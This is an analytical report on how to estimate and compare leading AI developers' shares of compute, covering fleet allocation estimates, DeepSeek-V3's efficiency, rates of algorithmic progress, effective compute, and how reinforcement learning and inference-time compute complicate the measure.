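Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes some work for DeepMind, because business customers use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google's cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

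$$0.5 \times 35\% + 0.5 \times 57\% = 46\%$$

Its 90 percent interval for this fraction runs from 32 to 67 percent. Varying that guess across the interval, with everything else held at its median, moves DeepMind's share of the five developers' total from 19 to 33 percent.

Google's accounts offer a weak check. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category that is mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI's research and development cost about $19 billion. If DeepMind spent a similar fraction of its budget on computing, it could have bought more computing than OpenAI, since Google makes many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. But the category also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of it pays for chips.

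Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and used many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that spending covers more than AI chips, so it doesn't show how the chips were divided. Industry analysts estimate that about half were used for recommendations. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs had between 33 and 80 percent of the running chips, and calls this range "pretty rough". If the other four developers are at their median estimates, the laboratory's share of the five developers' total would be between 11 and 22 percent.

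Epoch AI's intervals for 2024 are proportionally wider because neither company had said as much about its allocation. Epoch AI calls its 2024 range for DeepMind, 25 to 75 percent of Google's chips, "a fairly unprincipled guess", and DeepMind's lead at the end of that year depends on this range.

### Computation outside the fleet figures

The estimates treat OpenAI and Anthropic differently when a cloud company runs their models for its own customers. Epoch AI includes this computing for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it and counts all the revenue as its own. It probably made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. When Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, it paid for the computing and passed 20 percent of the revenue to OpenAI. Epoch AI leaves out most or all of this computing.

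Counting Microsoft's inference chips as part of OpenAI's fleet could raise OpenAI's share of the five companies' total from 28 to 33 percent. Excluding the cloud companies' inference chips from Anthropic's fleet instead would lower Anthropic's share from 19 to 18 percent. The case for counting Microsoft's chips has since weakened, because a renegotiation in April 2026 ended OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue from that inference.

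The comparison includes no Chinese developers. *AI Chip Owners* groups all Chinese companies' chips together, so it doesn't help estimate any one developer's fleet. Epoch AI believes that the five developers it covers had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026. If so, a missing developer had at most about as much as SpaceXAI. Adding one developer of that size would lower OpenAI's share from 28 to 26 percent, and adding several would lower it further. Epoch AI knows little about the AI laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon, and says they may have a lot of compute.

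H100e measures peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness also depends on things like its memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while their 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same H100e may therefore do very different amounts of work, especially if one has newer chips. Epoch AI also measures the compute available to a developer, so idle chips count in full.

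### Keeping only R&D compute

None of these figures is a share of training compute, because a fleet also includes chips used to run models for customers (inference). Subtracting inference compute gives a closer estimate, but only OpenAI's and Anthropic's published or leaked accounts are detailed enough to do this.

OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about half of its compute budget. Epoch AI reports $4.1 billion for Anthropic, which is 60 percent of Anthropic's compute budget. If both companies split their chips between R&D and other uses in the same proportions as their spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents for R&D and Anthropic had about 720,000.

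| Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's, 2025 | All compute | R&D only |
|---|---|---|
| By estimated fleet | 68% | 82% |
| By spending | 42% | 51% |

Removing inference brings Anthropic closer to OpenAI on both measures, because OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI's R&D figure is uncertain, and using the earlier projection of $9 billion would lower Anthropic's spending ratio to 46 percent. The choice between fleet and spending as the measure still changes the ratio far more than removing inference does.

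The same adjustment might put DeepMind first. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts, with little confidence, that DeepMind had roughly 1 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI. These figures still cover experiments as well as final training runs, and the final runs took a minority of R&D spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

### Changes during 2026

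The fleet estimates describe December 2025, and the balance has probably shifted since. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's analysis. Anthropic spent about $9 billion in the first half of 2026. If its fourth quarter matches the nearly $10 billion of its third, it will spend about $29 billion for the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion. Anthropic's spending would then be 58 percent of OpenAI's, up from 42 percent in 2025.

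Anthropic has also increased the fraction of its compute and infrastructure spending that goes to training, research and internal use, from at least 51 percent in the first half of 2025 to at least 66 percent in the first half of 2026. Its share of R&D compute has therefore probably grown faster than its share of all compute.

Some of Anthropic's new capacity came from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two data centres in Memphis, and part of the newer one. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e. If the contract had been in force at the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of the five companies' combined capacity would have been 24 percent instead of 19, and SpaceXAI's would have been 6 percent instead of 10.

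## How do gains in algorithmic efficiency separate compute from capability?

A developer with better methods or better data can train a more capable model with the same compute. If a new method helps all developers equally, it makes legal compute thresholds outdated but leaves the developers' relative positions unchanged. Compute shares become an inaccurate measure of relative capability when some developers are more efficient than others.

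### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example dates from December 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published a technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule its pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly 12 times as much. Its compute and parameter count imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which is similar to the other model's total, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

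DeepSeek kept that number low with a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, more than Llama, but most of them belong to small networks called experts. In 58 of its 61 layers, there are 256 of these, plus one that every token passes through. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts and uses only the top eight. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training would have taken 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama took.

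The design fails if a layer keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's score after every training step, lowering it slightly if the expert was overused and raising it if the expert was underused.

Two of V3's other well-known features saved money without reducing the number of operations much, if at all. In attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones, a model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek compresses these numbers, mainly to save memory when the model runs. It also trained V3 in 8-bit format, which makes each operation faster but doesn't remove any. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and each chip averaged about 343 trillion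 operations per second. That is 35 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak and 17 percent of its 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. In a test on a smaller model, this raised the score on a programming benchmark from 44.5 to 53.7 percent, while the score on MMLU, the exam in academic subjects, fell from 67.5 to 66.6. An improved training method can therefore help some abilities much more than others.

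The same is true of the comparison with Llama. These are DeepSeek's own measurements of both models before post-training:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 90.1 | 72.5 |
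| NaturalQuestions (factual recall) | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Text prediction error (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

V3 is well ahead in mathematics and programming, but Llama is slightly better at predicting text, which is what scaling laws describe. DeepSeek had increased the proportion of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains some of V3's lead in those areas. How much more efficient V3 was therefore depends on the ability being measured. Even on text prediction, it nearly matched Llama with about a twelfth of the compute. V3's share of the two models' combined compute was 8 percent.

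V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.3 million and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it covers only V3's own training, it also excludes the training of R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model that generated some of V3's post-training data. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D compute spending would have totaled about $24 million to $56 million.

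V3 is now two years old, and its lead over Llama is no longer strong evidence of DeepSeek's position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) counted DeepSeek among the "compute-poor" developers trying to keep up with the frontier. Chinese models had not fallen far behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said the gap might be widening.

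### Effective compute

One way to correct for such differences is to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method. If a developer needs only a fifth of the compute that the reference method would need for the same performance, its efficiency is 5. With e_i for the efficiency of developer i, its share of effective compute is

$$s_i = \frac{e_i C_i}{\sum_j e_j C_j}$$

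Suppose developer A trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and developer B trains one with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using algorithms that are five times as efficient. B uses 9 percent of their combined training compute. Adjusted for efficiency, B's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of A's, so B has 33 percent of their combined effective compute.

This result is only as accurate as the estimate of B's efficiency. At an efficiency of 2, B's share would be 17 percent, and at 20 it would be 67 percent. B's share exceeds A's once B is more than 10 times as efficient, because A has 10 times the compute. If both developers doubled their efficiency, the shares would stay the same.

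Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure. Measuring it requires working out how much compute the reference method would have needed, either by running that method at great expense or by extrapolating from smaller runs. Outsiders can do little more than infer a developer's efficiency from its benchmark scores. A share of effective compute calculated from those scores is largely a measure of capability expressed in FLOP.

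### How fast methods improve

Estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises differ by more than a factor of 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the lower estimates. It uses results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on standard collections of text, and adds time to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. In this version of the law, each parameter and training token counts for more in newer models, by a factor that grows exponentially over time.

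"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate comes from a formula chosen from about 90 variants, which did well at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit. It covers only pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements after pre-training were worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to total training compute.

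A newer estimate uses benchmarks of ability instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related each model's capability C_m to its training compute F_m:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here k says how much capability a given multiplication of compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods. The difficulty is that newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell which of the two made them better. To separate them, the researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain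 in efficiency was

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimates differ across the three model families, however. The first Llama models imply a fivefold gain each year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models that used the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40.

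The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability already reached. The analysis fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds that this requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

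Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. But some of the measured gain may not be real, because developers may have tuned newer models to popular benchmarks, or the benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. Part of the gain also comes from reasoning training, which makes models use more compute when they answer.

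To see how these rates would affect a fixed threshold, suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The table gives the compute needed for the same ability three years later. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute after three years (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $260,000 |
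| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central | 6 | 4.6 × 10²² | $32,000 |
| The same, lowest | 1 | 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| The same, highest | 50 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $56 |
| MIRI, lower | 16 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | $1,700 |
| MIRI, upper | 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | $32 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train the model would fall below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and even below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The highest rates are hard to believe over three years, because at 60 times a year, a single A100 chip running at peak speed could train the model in less than two days.

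Comparing individual models can give a rough check. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, six times as much as V3. DeepSeek ranks V3 with GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4, so efficiency must have risen at least 2.8-fold a year. But such comparisons can mislead. Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 would give a rise of about 360-fold a year, which reflects Llama's use of all its parameters for every token more than five months of progress.

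Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains by nearly a factor of 10. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms. This would matter for compute shares because private data is harder for rivals to copy than a published algorithm, so differences between developers would last longer.

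At these rates, a delay in adopting new methods could also make a developer's share of training compute overstate its share of effective compute. Suppose two developers use equal compute, but one is six months behind in its methods. The lagging developer has 50 percent of the training compute, but its share of effective compute would be 37 percent if efficiency triples each year, 29 percent if it rises sixfold, and 11 percent if it rises 60-fold.

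### Gains that grow with scale

All these calculations assume that a new method multiplies every developer's compute by the same number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the most important improvements multiplied some developers' compute more than others'.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and adding innovations from other research still left the total below 100-fold. The gains also overlapped. Together, the innovations they tested produced a 7.9-fold improvement, less than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

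They concluded that most of the missing improvement appears only at larger scales. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. Changing from Kaplan and colleagues' guidance on model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain that the researchers could account for.

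The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses per token. The analysis stops in 2023 and accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold, not 22,000-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25 percent, the two changes still made up most of the gain.

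If this is right, large developers have benefited most from new methods, even those that anyone could use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which using a mixture of experts is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

This creates a problem for compute shares that better measurement would not solve. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all adopt the same new method, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 4 at Alder's scale, 3 at Birch's and 2 at Cedar's.

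| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute share | Gain over the old method | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 62.5% | 4 | 71% |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 25% | 3 | 21% |
| Cedar | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 12.5% | 2 | 7% |

The last column uses the old method as the reference. If the new method is the reference instead, all three developers have an efficiency of 1, and their shares of effective compute are again 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent. Both calculations are correct, and the definition of effective compute does not determine which to use. Gundlach and colleagues found the same ambiguity in rates of progress. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those transformers.

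Davidson argues that the distortion is small if a company compares new methods with last year's. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 methods would match the 2025 methods at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. Most of the gain would therefore remain without the increase in compute.

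Davidson's comparison is meant to help assess whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own methods without more chips, but it could also make effective compute shares less arbitrary. Every developer's methods would have to be measured against the same recent reference, and companies would have to publish their scaling results, as Davidson also recommends.

### Does efficiency change the order of developers?

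Better methods let a small developer do what only a large one could do before, but they also let the large one do more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Its definition of efficiency also includes cheaper chips. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which illustrates the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer still spending $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than before.

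In their model, the developers that spend the most on compute reach each new ability first. Companies with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the leaders have reached newer abilities. Ranking developers by compute therefore gives the correct order of capability at any given moment, even though each ability spreads.

This conclusion depends on everyone having equal access to better methods. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders benefit more, because they hire many of the best researchers and have stopped publishing much of what they learn. The leaders have also increased their spending faster than others. But their advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers can still catch up while the leaders have little left to gain. Followers can also obtain abilities without training for them, by downloading or stealing a leader's model.

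Epoch AI similarly concludes that developers with about a tenth of the frontier companies' compute could catch up only if some source of efficiency helped them much more than it helped the leaders. New ideas probably don't give them that advantage, because testing ideas takes compute and the leaders pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even allowing for the lower cost of living in China.

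Copying helps more, and it can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too, and a follower that copies a method still has to spend months on a new training run. Training on a rival's outputs is the most effective shortcut, and Epoch AI guesses that it makes the gap several times smaller without closing it. The evidence for all this is limited.

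Tenfold differences in compute may therefore rank developers fairly well, but smaller differences are less reliable, and there are exceptions even among the leading developers. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while GPT-5's probably took less than the 0.6 × 10²⁶ used for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the 2025 capability scale of Ho and colleagues, and Grok 4 scores 2.51. With their average value of k, that gap corresponds to a 2.3-fold difference in effective compute. Of the two models' combined total, GPT-5 would account for at most 11 percent of training compute but about 70 percent of effective compute.

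The exact percentages are unreliable because they combine two uncertain compute estimates with a value of k that comes from Llama models. But the compute estimates would have to be off by about a factor of eight for the two models to have used equal compute. Anthropic may be another exception, since McCandlish has said that some frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can help test how well compute predicts which developers are ahead. Epoch AI describes their lag behind the frontier as roughly constant, and this example assumes a lag of about four months. The table shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need to match the leader's current model, first if the developer's compute stays constant and then if it quadruples every year.

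| Efficiency gain per year | Delay with constant compute | Delay with compute growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Every delay in the table is longer than four months. If followers' compute grows fourfold a year, a four-month lag would fit a training compute gap of 2.3 to 6 times, depending on how fast efficiency improves. A gap of that size is plausible because the tenfold gap is between whole compute budgets, and Epoch AI finds that open developers' training runs have not fallen nearly as far behind, though the gap has grown. Benchmarks may also understate the lag, since models trained on a rival's outputs tend to do better on familiar tests than in general use.

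In late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the whole group was separated by a little over four months of progress. If a leader used four times as much compute as an open-weight follower four months behind it, the leader's share of their combined compute would be 80 percent. But in the year after the leader first reached a dangerous ability, only the leader would have it for just four months. For the other eight months, anyone could download a model with the same ability.

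## How do reinforcement learning and inference-time compute change the measure?

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each new generation of its GPT models with far more compute than the last. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. If two different companies had made these models, the company with the better one would have had the smaller share of training compute.

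Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning in post-training to produce "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, one developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Another gets the same overall performance by spending $20 million and $2 million, which is about 10 percent of their combined spending.

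The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The size of GPT-5's own training run is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumes that RL added between 10 and 200 percent to the pre-training compute. With that range, a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training would have used between 2.0 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

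GPT-4.5's total is no more certain. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure apparently inferred from benchmark scores. That would mean GPT-5 used only about a fifth less compute. But when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending, it assumed that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30 to 50 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, that comes to 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An estimate based on scores will be too low for a model that performs poorly for its size, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. If the hardware figures are right, GPT-5 used between 7 and 54 percent as much compute as GPT-4.5.

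OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because RL on a larger model needs more experiments and more good training tasks, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the GPT trend with a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. A developer's training compute can therefore fall because of a product deadline, even while its models keep improving.

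### The return to larger runs

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep getting gains from RL while adding little compute. By one estimate, they could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute, RL would match pre-training in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably increase the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI added that a shortage of good text or RL tasks might still limit training.

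Data centers soon had the capacity for larger runs. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, those runs would total about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was the first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. Neither article gives a FLOP figure, but if the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 30 to 50 percent of their peak, they performed roughly 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If they were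 Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which are about two and a half times as fast, the range is 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷.

Even the bottom of the lower range is more than four times Epoch AI's median for GPT-5, so the forecast was probably right. But Infobae gives no source for the length of the run, and each chip would have performed fewer operations during any part of the run spent on RL.

OpenAI has also released figures on how well its models predict text before any post-training, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-4.5 did better than both. It then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Larger training runs would explain the improvement, but so would better data or methods. The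 Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

If the figures are accurate, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A share based on pre-training compute would not have reflected that progress.

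### Counting reinforcement learning

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. During RL, generating attempts therefore takes most of the operations once the model generates more than three times as many tokens as it trains on.

Writing takes up most of the time well before it takes up most of the operations, because chips run further below their peak speed while a model generates text. Suppose a model learns from every token it writes, and the chips run at 5 percent of their peak speed during writing and 35 percent during learning. Writing then accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70 percent of the time.

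RL looks much larger in chip-hours than in FLOP. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggesting that the model's RL took as much compute as its pre-training. If the chart measures operations, RL was half of the total. If it measures chip-hours, and the chips ran at 10 percent of peak in RL and 40 percent in pre-training, RL was a fifth of the operations.

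Most developers disclose even less. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph of the model's score against RL compute with no numbers on the compute axis. A later version of the graph gave only relative amounts. In November 2025, Ord guessed that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not yet matched pre-training compute but was probably close.

Missing RL figures would do no harm to compute shares if every developer used RL in the same proportion. Let P_i be developer i's pre-training compute and r_i the ratio of its RL compute to its pre-training compute:

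$$s_i = \frac{P_i(1+r_i)}{\sum_j P_j(1+r_j)}$$

If all the r's are equal, the factor (1 + r) cancels. But Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 alone, 10 to 200 percent, is wide enough to change the developers' order. Suppose the totals given earlier for Alder, Birch and Cedar cover only pre-training, that Birch's RL took twice as much compute as its pre-training, and that RL added 10 percent each for Alder and Cedar.

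| Developer | Pre-training (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | Share with all RL counted | Share if Birch's RL is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | 44% | 64% |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 48% | 23% |
| Cedar | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.06 × 10²⁶ | 9% | 13% |

Birch has the largest share of training compute when everything is counted, but its share appears to be less than half of Alder's when outsiders don't know about its RL compute. Keeping that compute secret would make Birch look safer and both of its rivals look more dangerous. In 2024, RL typically added about 1 percent to training compute, so leaving it out made almost no difference.

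### One model at many budgets

After training, a model's performance can still vary greatly with how much computation it uses to answer. It can write a longer chain of thought, make many attempts at a problem and keep the best, or divide the work among several agents. According to Infobae, Astra has a lead agent that proposes a hypothesis and directs other agents, which test alternatives and check the results in parallel.

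The cost of inference rises in proportion to the number of tokens. InfoCity gives Astra's price as $50 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token answer costs 10 cents. If a hundred agents each wrote 50,000 tokens on one hard problem, the output would cost $250. The model's parameters and training compute are the same in both cases.

Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to recognise a success. If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

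$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

A computer can check a formal proof, and an attacker can see whether an attempted break-in worked. But if a model generates 100 essays or medical diagnoses, someone still has to work out which one is good.

Ord finds that on several benchmarks, using 100 times as much inference-time compute often raises a reasoning model's score from about 20 to 80 percent. OpenAI's o1 improved at that rate on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another edition. Several families of OpenAI models improve at a similar rate on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, according to the organisers' plots of scores at different budgets. But some models level off below 80 percent, and others improve more slowly.

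A ranking of developers by capability therefore depends on how much inference compute their models are allowed to use. On one of OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as its successor, o3, to reach the same score. A customer willing to pay for the extra tokens could get o3's results on that test from o1, which was trained with much less RL.

### How much RL matches more inference

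Ord's main finding is that RL compute buys improvement much more slowly than inference-time compute does. The two graphs that OpenAI published with o1 each cover a 100-fold range of compute and report scores on AIME. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66. The RL line is roughly half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. If I is the factor by which a developer multiplies inference and R the factor for RL, the gains are equal when

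$$R \approx I^2$$

Matching a 100-fold increase in inference would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL. That figure is rounded. The slope of the first RL graph implies about 4,300, and the slope of a graph from the launch of o3 implies about 7,400. The o3 graph gives the estimate some support, as it shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent with a 10,000-fold increase in RL across o1 and o3 together.

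To compare RL with pre-training, Ord adds two older estimates, which equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If T, I and R are the factors by which pre-training, inference and RL compute must grow for the same improvement, then I ≈ T^(3/2), and so R ≈ T³. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to produce a similar jump.

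At first, developers could still improve models through RL with little extra compute because they had started with so little RL. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes RL from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute. This raises total training compute by only 9 percent, but improves the model as much as using three times as many tokens for every answer. If one of two otherwise identical developers had made that increase, their shares of the pair's combined compute would be 52 and 48 percent. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

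The evidence for these claims is thin. The RL curves come from one company and one competition. Ord also observes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two other benchmarks, and says this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 had, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. The evidence for the million-fold figure is even weaker, because one of the two estimates behind it comes from board game experiments.

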